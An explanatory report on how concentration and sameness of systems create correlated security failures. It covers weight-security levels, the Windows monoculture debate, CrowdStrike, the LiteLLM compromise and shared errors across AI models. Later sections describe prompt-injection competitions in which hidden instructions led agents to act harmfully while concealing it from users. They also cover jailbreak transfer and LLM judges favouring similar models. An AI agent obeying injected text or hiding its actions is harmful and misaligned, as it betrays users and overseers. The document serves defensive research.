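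The pool of keys probably increased the reward too, since a company with thousands of customers' keys is an obvious place to look for keys to steal. Fireworks links the first breach to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models. Greig reports that Google's security teams have seen such thefts lead to more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and as much as $1 million in total at some organisations.

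There is little evidence that concentration made the break-ins more likely to succeed. Fireworks has not explained the first break-in, and the second came through a hosting company, which a small provider might also have used. The losses were also far smaller than a complete theft of Fireworks' holdings would have been. A company that keeps its customers' accounts well separated can get some of the protection that spreading them across several companies would provide.

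Using open-weight models didn't protect these customers, because an outside company ran the models.

### Security levels for model weights

For model weights, the most important factor is whether the few holders can keep out the attackers who want them. The usual scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), which defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's security company.

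Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies. A group of security specialists from AI companies, government and elsewhere is trying to make such protection possible by 2028 or 2029. Their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

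One proposed design for protecting model weights is itself a form of concentration. The weights would sit in enclaves, which are groups of machines that run only approved code. Each enclave would be in a single building, on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on the rate at which data can leave would slow a thief who had beaten every other defence. For example, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to leave over a link limited to one megabit a second.

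The plan still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks. The group is also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Keeping each enclave in one building helps protect the weights, but it may make training a model across distant sites impractical.

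Developers have said more about the security level they are aiming for than the one they have reached. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. The blog ailabwatch objected that the company gave no details that would make those plans credible. Anthropic says its current security standard should protect against most attempts to steal its model weights. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy also covers insiders, and its advice to the industry names SL4.

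Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had launched the "moonshot" research projects in its security plans, which aim for unprecedented levels of protection. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company does not treat its security goals as hard commitments. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Without an audit, outsiders mostly have to rely on a developer's own claims about how secure its weights are.

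The case for having few holders is weaker when the attacker is a powerful state, because each holder is then easier to steal from. If such an attacker has a 90% chance of success against each of five developers, it is almost certain to succeed against at least one, and reducing the five to one would lower its chance only to 90%. Against criminals whom each developer stops 95% of the time, the same change would cut the risk of a theft from 22.6% to 5%.

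### Why incidents do not give a rate

Mythos and Fireworks show how break-ins happen, but they can't show whether concentrated systems are easier to break into. Answering that would require counting attempts, including failed ones, on both concentrated systems and comparable smaller targets.

An invented example shows why both counts matter.

| | 10 large providers | 1,000 small providers |
|---|---|---|
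| Serious attempts in a year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Successful break-ins, each at a different provider | 2 | 20 |
| Share of providers broken into | 20% | 2% |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.1% | 1% |

In this example, a large provider is ten times as likely as a small one to suffer a break-in during the year, even though each attempt on it is only a tenth as likely to succeed. There are a hundred times as many small providers as large ones, so someone who didn't know this and saw only the total number of break-ins in each group would think that small providers had the worse problem.

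News reports may distort even that number. If only one in twenty break-ins at small providers became public, readers would hear of two at large providers and one at a small one. Large providers have more customers who may have to send notices of their own, as Uber did, and journalists have more reason to investigate break-ins at large providers. Some providers, like the three in the Dragos study, don't know they have an intruder.

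The canary tokens in that study could supply part of the missing evidence. If researchers planted the same number of tokens with large and small providers for the same length of time, they could compare how often each group leaked them. They would still need the providers' own records of failed attacks to work out how often attacks succeed.

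## How does sameness turn one flaw into many failures?

When companies run the same software, an attack that works on one may work on thousands of others. Otherwise, an intruder usually has to start again at each company. Security specialists worked out many of the arguments about this danger of homogeneity twenty years ago, in a dispute over Microsoft Windows.

### The 2003 argument about Windows

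In 2002, Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that this dominance endangered national security. Its seven authors included Dan Geer, the lead author, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier.

They first described two kinds of attack that could harm a whole society. One hits something unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls. There are few such targets, so a country can put its best people and plenty of money into guarding them. The other starts a cascade, in which every infected computer infects others. Most computers at risk from a cascade belong to people who are not security experts and don't want to be.

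Recent worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, had shown that cascades were possible. Nimda, in 2001, could use any of five flaws to get into a Windows machine. Slammer followed in January 2003. It carried no harmful instructions, but it searched for new victims so fast that the traffic alone disrupted the internet. Healey (2026) writes in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that it infected essentially every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. The investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week because of Slammer. Geer and colleagues wrote that these worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

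Popularity makes a product more attractive to attack and also helps a worm to spread, as the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) pointed out. Suppose an infected computer tries to infect 20 others at random before someone cleans it up. If 94% of computers have the flaw that the worm exploits, each infected machine infects about 19 more. If only 4% have it, each infects fewer than one on average, and the worm dies out.

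Geer and colleagues accepted that spare computers work well against random faults, but a spare with the same flaw as the original falls to the same worm. A different kind of computer might survive, just as a farmer who grows several crops may still have something to harvest after a blight.

They also thought Windows had an unusual number of flaws. It had roughly four to six times as much code as its competitors. They inferred that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws by assuming that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. This is the weakest step in the argument, because they did not count the flaws.

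There was better evidence that owners left known flaws open. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Microsoft had issued 39 essential patches by mid-September 2003, and few users could keep up. Operators of critical systems were also wary of installing patches that might break something.

Customers had difficulty leaving Windows because Microsoft tied Office closely to it, and people needed Office to exchange documents. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to make Microsoft publish the specifications that rival programs needed and offer Office on other operating systems. They also proposed that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry.

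They claimed that this cap would remove the monoculture risk. The cap would have limited the worst case, since a Windows worm would have left half the computers working. But it would hardly have stopped worms from spreading. With half of all computers vulnerable, each infected machine in the example above would still infect ten others.

The trade association that published the report had opposed Microsoft's dominance for years. Geer lost his job at the consultancy @stake the same week. According to Udell's *Monoculture on the Potomac*, most news reports suggested that the company had fired him over the report, while some said he had resigned. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that little had changed three years later, because standardising on one system was still cheaper.

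### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Homogeneity can make failures come together without changing how many there are on average. Suppose there are N systems, and each has a probability p of failing in a given year. The correlation r between any two of them is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is Np, whatever r is. The variance, which measures how widely the number of failures varies from year to year, is

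Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

Each system contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of systems adds r times that amount. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to interpret because it is a number of failures.

With 100 systems and a 1% chance of failure, the average is always one failure a year.

| Correlation r | Average failures, 100 systems | Standard deviation, 100 systems | Standard deviation, 10,000 systems, as a share of all systems |
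|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 9.9% |

When r is 1, all the systems fail together in one year out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other years. Independent systems have at least one failure in about 63% of years, but five or more fail in the same year only about once in 290 years. Someone who watched both groups for ten years would probably conclude that the identical systems were safer, because there is a 90% chance that none of them would fail in that time.

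Adding more copies helps little when their failures are correlated. If systems fail independently, going from 100 to 10,000 of them cuts the standard deviation of the share that fails from 1 percentage point to 0.1. If their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, the same increase barely changes the standard deviation.

Correlation changes the average loss only if the harm from one failure depends on the others. Failures often do more harm when they coincide. Suppose the systems belong to 100 hospitals, which can cover for one another as long as no more than five are down. An average of about 0.0006 hospitals a year would fail without cover if the systems were independent, compared with 0.95 if they were identical, which is more than a thousand times as many.

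Systems from different suppliers may still tend to fail together. Experiments have found that independently written programs often fail on the same inputs, and researchers have measured shared errors in AI models too.

### The cost of an exploit

The formula takes the chance of failure as given, but attackers choose what to attack. An attacker can develop an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) once and then use it on every system with that flaw.

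Suppose 1,000 systems are each worth $1,000 to an attacker, and an exploit costs $300,000. If the systems are identical, one exploit brings in $1 million. If they are split equally into ten variants with no flaws in common, an exploit brings in only $100,000, so a profit-seeking attacker won't attack any of them.

As with the divided databases, this protection disappears once attacks are cheap enough. If each exploit costs $50,000, the attacker can spend $500,000 to exploit all ten variants and still take the full $1 million. Having ten variants instead of one only reduces the attacker's profit from $950,000 to $500,000. The owners would need more than 20 variants to deter the attack.

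AI is making exploits cheaper. Healey cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview, starting from known flaws, produced eight distinct exploits within a few hours for well under $20,000. Even if $20,000 bought only one exploit, deterring an attacker in this example would take more than 50 variants, and there aren't 50 mainstream operating systems. The test result doesn't apply to every attack, since fixes are usually available for known flaws, and an attacker has to reach the victims and make money from them.

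Diversity may still give defenders more time. Ten exploits take longer to prepare than one, and the first attack can warn the owners of the other variants. That advantage shrinks if the attacker prepares several exploits in advance and releases them together, as Nimda's creator did.

Defenders of identical systems also pay only once to find and fix each flaw, which is an advantage of homogeneity. If searching a system for flaws and fixing them costs $50,000, the owners of 1,000 identical systems can share a single search. With ten variants, they would need ten searches for the same protection.

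### The case for one well-kept system

Marcus Ranum, a security specialist, thought the monoculture argument was mistaken. Two computers with the same operating system can still have different settings, patches and firewalls. *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (Securosis, 2010) summarises the points he made when he returned to the subject that year: owners patch at different rates, some systems are only loosely connected to others, and comparisons with living things are misleading.

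By then, Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, partly agreed. His *Software Monoculture* gives the example of the Storm worm, which infected between one million and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Antivirus programs, locked-down networks and other differences had protected the rest.

But small differences do not protect against every flaw, and they did little to stop Slammer. In notes on a 2004 debate, the blogger cdevers (2004) writes that one speaker thought Ranum had too much faith in the diversity of Windows software.

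Variety also takes a lot of work to maintain. Schneier thought that one operating system set up by experts was far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) asked whether a company's staff could secure eight kinds of web server and five kinds of database better than one of each. A company with ten systems that each needed patches as often as Microsoft's did in 2003 would have had one or two patches to test every day.

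*Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) presents both sides of the debate. Dave Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft, pointed out that an airline standardises its fleet to keep down the cost of buying, running and maintaining it, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

This is a good argument against variety within one company, but it still allows for variety between companies. Some readers made a similar point in reply to Schneier's essay. One wrote that if half of a country's companies used a different system, half the country would still be running after a disastrous virus. Each company would need experts in only one system.

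But such variety requires enough good alternatives. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation with operating systems from ten unrelated vendors would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from one flaw, but he doubted that anyone could name more than three realistic options. Schneier thought "two is little better than one".

He was right about deterrence but too pessimistic about the worst case. In the exploit example, each of two variants would be worth $500,000 to an attacker, which still justifies spending $300,000 on an exploit. But if 100 identical systems have a 1% chance of all failing in a year, splitting them into two halves that fail independently, each with the same 1% chance, cuts the chance of losing everything to one in 10,000.

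In 2007, Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), distinguishes three types of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of homogeneity | Main defence |
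|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a computer | Helps, because experts can perfect one setup | A fixed, expert-made setup |
| Technology | Errors in the software | Harms, because one exploit works everywhere | Automatic variation between copies |
| Trust | One computer's trust in another | Helps, because attackers have fewer kinds of flaw to try | Less trust between computers |

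Using a variety of systems can give an attacker more ways in, just as using more providers can. If each kind of computer has an independent 5% chance of having a usable flaw, a network with ten kinds has about a 40% chance of being open to attack. Trust between computers therefore matters, because an intruder who gets into one can easily move to any others that trust it.

The workshop's answer to technology attacks was to make copies of the same program differ automatically. Windows Vista, for example, loaded parts of the operating system at random places in memory. An exploit that relies on a fixed memory location will then usually miss and crash the program. Staff still have only one system to learn and patch, but an attacker faces many slightly different ones. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture combined with this kind of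 automatic diversity is "a very sensible defense".

According to the workshop report, automatic diversity also has drawbacks. Attackers had already defeated some forms of it, and crashing is a poor defence for a system that has to keep running. The participants believed that configuration mistakes were the main weakness of the time, but had no data to confirm it. Random placement in memory also does not protect against a faulty or malicious update, because the update runs as part of the program.

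Geer himself later called the choice between having all computers alike and having them all different difficult. In ACM Queue, a computing magazine, he wrote that each had advantages.

### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows on the computers of many large organisations. Early on 19 July 2024 (UTC), the company sent these computers a small data file meant to help the software recognise a method of attack. The software tried to read 21 pieces of information when it had only 20, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

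CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many affected computers could not stay on long enough to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the fault hit 8.5 million Windows machines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters also lost systems. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

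The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Storm infected at most about the same share, which Schneier had taken as a sign that variety was working. But CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that provide essential services. Sameness can therefore do great harm even when the shared component is rare overall, if it is common among the systems that matter most.

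There was no attacker, and the number of copies was only part of the problem. CrowdStrike had centralised control over this part of its customers' computers and sent the change to all of them at once. If it had started with one computer in a hundred and stopped at the first crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since adopted gradual releases, which are slower but let all customers keep the same software.

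### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program use AI services from many suppliers, so, like a gateway, it can be a single point of failure for all of them.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM library on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download software written in Python. The likely origin, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), was another shared tool, a security scanner called Trivy that LiteLLM's developers used and that attackers had already compromised. The malicious versions looked for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

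PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the index blocked them. Earlier, LiteLLM's developers had said the versions were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* had counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best, since it runs the index and published its count later. There may be far fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems can install the same library many times a day.

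More than half of the installations during the attack were safe. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, while downloads of the malicious versions averaged just under 800 a minute. PyPI infers that 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version. The others were pinned, meaning they were set to use a particular older version. This supports Ranum's point that copies of the same software may not all be in the same state.

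Developers who built other software on LiteLLM had taken less care. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on it directly, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. Someone who installed one of these packages might not have known that it included LiteLLM.

Mercor, whose leaked data helped an online group find Anthropic's Mythos model, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The companies' own computers downloaded the malicious code, so the attackers did not have to break into each company separately.

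The theft could also spread like a worm, because some of the stolen credentials might let the attackers publish malicious versions of other software, which would then steal more credentials. The same campaign compromised another package, telnyx, and the compromised package stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

PyPI advises programmers to wait, for example three days, before installing a new release. Waiting that long would have avoided both malicious packages. But waiting works only if someone notices the problem in the meantime. FutureSearch says the LiteLLM attack was noticed because a mistake in the malware made it start more and more copies of itself. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends making an exception for them.

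### Healey's forecast

Security fixes have become more urgent. Five years ago, about ten months passed between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack, according to Healey. The gap is now three hours, but organisations take an average of 243 days to install a patch.

He argues that widespread flaws may soon be the main cause of security incidents again, as they were when large worm outbreaks were common. By one estimate he cites, worms caused over $250 billion of damage, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004. Worms then became less of a problem, partly because Microsoft halted work on new Windows features for two months and taught 8,500 employees to write safer software, and partly because companies added more layers of defence. Professional criminals and spies became more active, and more of them used deception to stay hidden inside a network. AI may reverse this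 shift by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. Even before Mythos, the number of flaws that were both severe and easy to exploit had risen by 36% in a year.

The gap between three hours and 243 days somewhat exaggerates the danger. Three hours is the time until the first attack on anyone, and most organisations will not be attacked first. Many also presumably install urgent patches much faster than average. But an organisation that takes even a week is now exposed for most of that time, which was much less likely when attackers needed months.

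Healey does not expect the danger to last for ever. Once AI has found most of the flaws in existing software and people have fixed them, attackers may have to rely on deception again. Widely shared software could benefit most, because one fix can protect everyone who installs it. Mozilla's work on Firefox with Mythos is an early example.

In the meantime, he expects the best protection to come from a few large AI companies, which can analyse far more data than their customers can. This protection would often not reach factory controls, medical devices and home routers. Most countries outside the United States and China would have to rely on foreign companies, if they could afford them. The US government has already briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, so customers could lose this protection even without a successful attack.

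## Do AI models from different developers share weaknesses?

Buying AI from several developers protects against a shared failure only if their models fail in different cases. Programmers can compare the code of two operating systems line by line to see what they share, but a model's weights don't show where it will go wrong, so researchers have to test AI models to see whether they fail together.

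Researchers look for two kinds of shared weakness. A shared error is a mistake that several models make on the same ordinary question, without any attacker. A shared opening is a weakness that lets the same attack work on several models. One doesn't imply the other, since two models might both get the same historical date wrong but be vulnerable to different attacks.

### Why separately built models may be alike

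Developers train their models on much of the same text, because they all draw on the public internet. If a mistake is common online, many models may learn it. Most language models also use the same basic kind of neural network, called a transformer. Developers then train them further in similar ways, by giving them sample instructions and answers, rewarding answers that people prefer and teaching them to refuse harmful requests. Gaps in these methods could leave many models with the same weaknesses.

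Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, links models more directly. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gives several examples. DeepSeek used reasoning data from its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama). The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families also use distillation. A company that adds a Llama model to avoid depending on DeepSeek could therefore end up with one trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

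### Shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

Two accurate models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

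| Leaderboard | Average pair chose the same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture, but each factor added less than eight percentage points to the rate of agreement. On Hugging Face, a typical pair with neither in common would still have chosen the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

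Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the AI company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying both would have given a customer almost no variety, even though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models.

They also simulated a job market in which twenty companies each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates, so the difference may not all be harmful.

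Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy in a different way. In its simplest form, it is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each answer.

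Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that similarities between one developer's models would not affect the result. On both test sets, models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Shared weaknesses are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model graded free-text answers, it marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges that Goel and colleagues tried, models similar to the judge got higher marks than their accuracy could explain.

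Forecasting can test for shared weaknesses without multiple-choice questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The events had already been decided, so each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

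None of these studies establishes why the models agree. Goel and colleagues found a steeper trend among models that developers had trained to follow instructions, which suggests that similar methods for this training contribute. They also compared transformers with Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture might not add enough variety. Their figures suggest that it could still help. The instruction-trained Mamba model scored about 0.06 for similarity with comparable Llama and Mistral models, while a Falcon transformer scored 0.16 to 0.17. But this is only one Mamba model, and its training data may also have been different.

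Spiro found a hint that the models learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to err in the same topic areas as the models did later. With only five topic areas to compare, the match could be a coincidence.

### How much agreement is too much?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenged how researchers measure shared errors. They argue that researchers must decide how much agreement to expect before calling it excessive, and that this depends on which baseline they use and which models and questions they include. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

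Unrelated models can look similar if the baseline ignores question difficulty. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and two unrelated models each have a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 10% chance of getting a hard one right. Each is right half the time overall, so a baseline based only on accuracy would have them both right or both wrong on 50% of questions. The actual figure is 82%, because both usually succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones. The simple formula above then gives a score of (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.64, which suggests strong similarity. With a baseline that accounts for difficulty, the expected agreement is also 82%, so the score is 0.

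Tempting wrong answers can have a similar effect. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and one attracts 75% of all mistakes while the other two split the rest equally. Two unrelated models that both get the question wrong will choose the same answer about 59% of the time. That is almost the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM, against a baseline of 33%.

The choice of models to test matters because researchers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong. If three models from one developer all miss the same ten questions, someone who tests only those three will conclude that the questions are hard. But if seven models from other developers get them right, the questions look easy, and the first three models turn out to share a weakness.

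Jo and colleagues tested both effects. They reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with a standard statistical model from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. They treated every possible answer as a separate item to account for tempting wrong answers as well. On HELM, most of the correlation between AI models disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. They found almost no excess correlation among OpenAI's models alone. It appeared only as they added models from other developers.

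The HELM result therefore has two possible explanations. The models may make the same mistakes only because some questions are difficult, or they may be so alike that their shared mistakes make questions look difficult. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right.

Jo and colleagues were more confident about the Hugging Face data, which covers a wider range of developers. Some correlation remained after they allowed for difficulty, and the models grouped more closely by developer than by the subjects they were good at. They concluded that these models share some weaknesses.

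Goel and colleagues had also checked for difficulty by splitting the questions according to how many models got them right, and found only slightly more similarity on the hardest ones. The two results may be compatible, because equally difficult questions can differ in how tempting one wrong answer is, and this check would not have detected that difference.

This dispute most directly affects the overall amount of agreement, such as the 60% on HELM. It could also affect the finding that better models are more alike, since the questions that good models still get wrong may be the most misleading ones. It has less effect on the finding that pairs of models from the same company agree more than other pairs, because all the pairs answered the same questions.

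Spiro's result has the same problem, though Jo and colleagues did not analyse his forecasts. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be 50 points too low when the event happened and 50 points too high when it didn't. To show that the models are unusually alike, Spiro would need to compare them with people who answered the same questions about as accurately.

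For someone who wants a backup, though, how often both models fail together matters more than why. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 41% of questions, while a calculation based only on their accuracy predicts 25%. A hospital that used the second model to check the first would miss many more errors than it expected, even though the models had nothing in common.

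### Attacks that work on several models

Researchers test for shared vulnerabilities with deliberate attacks instead of ordinary questions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 models from nine developers. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and not reveal it to the user.

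The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models to measure transfer, which is how often an attack built against one model also works on another. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

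*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, interprets high transfer as a sign that models share underlying weaknesses. That may be right, but a strong attack can also transfer to a model because that model is easy to beat. The better evidence for a shared flaw is that one attack template, with small changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

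The transfer rates may also be too high. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so some of the attacks may have been general from the start. They also knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker usually would. The sample was small, at 44 attacks.

Even so, the results suggest that developers most need to hear about attacks on the strongest models, including their competitors'. The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Only the British and American government AI institutes received the full set.

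Whether a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another seems to depend on how similar the models are, as well as on the strength of the jailbreak. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that models which process harmless text in similar ways tend to share more weaknesses, and that distillation can increase this overlap.

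### Systemic adversarial robustness

Transfer shows how many models a single attack can break. But an attacker who wants to break many models may be willing to use several attacks, though not a different one for each. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed a measure of how many attacks are needed.

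Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of distinct attacks needed to break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. If the pool has five models and the chosen share is all of them, the value is 0.2 when one attack breaks every model and 1 when five different attacks are needed.

| Pool | What each attack breaks | Attacks needed | Systemic adversarial robustness |
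|---|---|---|---|
| First | One attack breaks A, B and C; another breaks D and E | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Second | Each attack breaks only one model | 5 | 5/5 = 1 |

An ordinary test would show only that an attacker can break every model in both pools. The attacker has to find two and a half times as many attacks to do this in the second pool. If breaking three of the five models is enough, the scores are 0.2 for the first pool and 0.6 for the second. When no set of attacks can break the chosen share of models, the score is 1 by definition.

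This score quantifies the argument about the cost of exploits. The ten software variants in the earlier example would score 1 because they had no flaws in common. If one exploit worked on all ten, they would score 0.1.

Finding the smallest set of attacks is too slow for large models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead look for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. This can take more attacks than necessary, so their estimates are upper limits on the number needed, and the models might be even easier to break together than estimated.

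Researchers first tried the measure on three pools of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. In the first pool, the programs differed only in their random starting weights. In the second, they also differed in their training, and in the third, in their architecture as well. The attacks slightly changed an image so that a program would misread it. When only very small changes were allowed, the most varied pool was clearly harder to break than the other two.

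The 20 programs in the most varied pool were then trained further on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single teacher model. Breaking 85% of them afterwards took substantially fewer attacks. Each program on its own was still about as hard to break as before, so testing them one at a time would have missed the change.

However, the programs had trained on the same 240,000 images as well as learning from the same teacher. A comparison group trained on those images with the correct labels and no teacher would have shown how much of the effect came from the teacher.

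### The language-model results

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then tested two pools of language models, one with five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other with eight models from five developers. They trained each pool in two rounds of distillation, first on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and then on text from Claude Opus. The second teacher is Opus 4.6 in the paper's main text but Opus 4.5 in an appendix.

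An attack counted as a success if an automatic judge found that a model had given a harmful response to a request it should have refused. The table shows the number of attacks needed to break every model in the pool, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

| Stage | Pool of six | Pool of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 3.258 | 5.408 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 | 3.072 | 4.072 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus | 1.728 | 3.824 |

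When divided by the number of models, systemic adversarial robustness falls from 0.54 to 0.29 in the pool of six and from 0.68 to 0.48 in the pool of eight. Other methods of generating attacks produced the same general trend.

The first round reduced the number of attacks by 6% in the pool of six and 25% in the pool of eight. The second round reduced it by 44% in the pool of six and 6% in the pool of eight. So neither teacher was consistently worse for security.

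The models' weaknesses also overlapped a lot before any distillation. Breaking half of the original pool of six took about 1.2 attacks on average, so one attack was often enough to break three models. In the pool of eight, breaking half took about two attacks. Distillation can't explain this overlap unless some of the models had already learned from the same teacher.

### Was it the shared teacher?

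The experiments on language models had no control group that could separate the effect of a shared teacher from the effect of further training. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the material is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies that found this with standard training data. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that repeatedly training a model on its own harmless answers, with no other teacher, can also make it less safe.

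Weaker safeguards could lower the number of attacks needed to break every model without making the models' weaknesses more alike. Suppose each attack has a 50% chance of breaking each of six models, independently. If we count only attacks that break at least one more model, breaking all six takes about 3.0 attacks on average. If further training makes every model easier to break and raises the chance to 80%, the average falls to about 1.9. That drop is similar to the one in the second round for the pool of six, even though the models in this example still fail independently.

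The study's method of counting failures adds to the problem. A model that complies with an unaltered harmful request counts as broken without any attack, so training that made models less likely to refuse would directly reduce the number of attacks.

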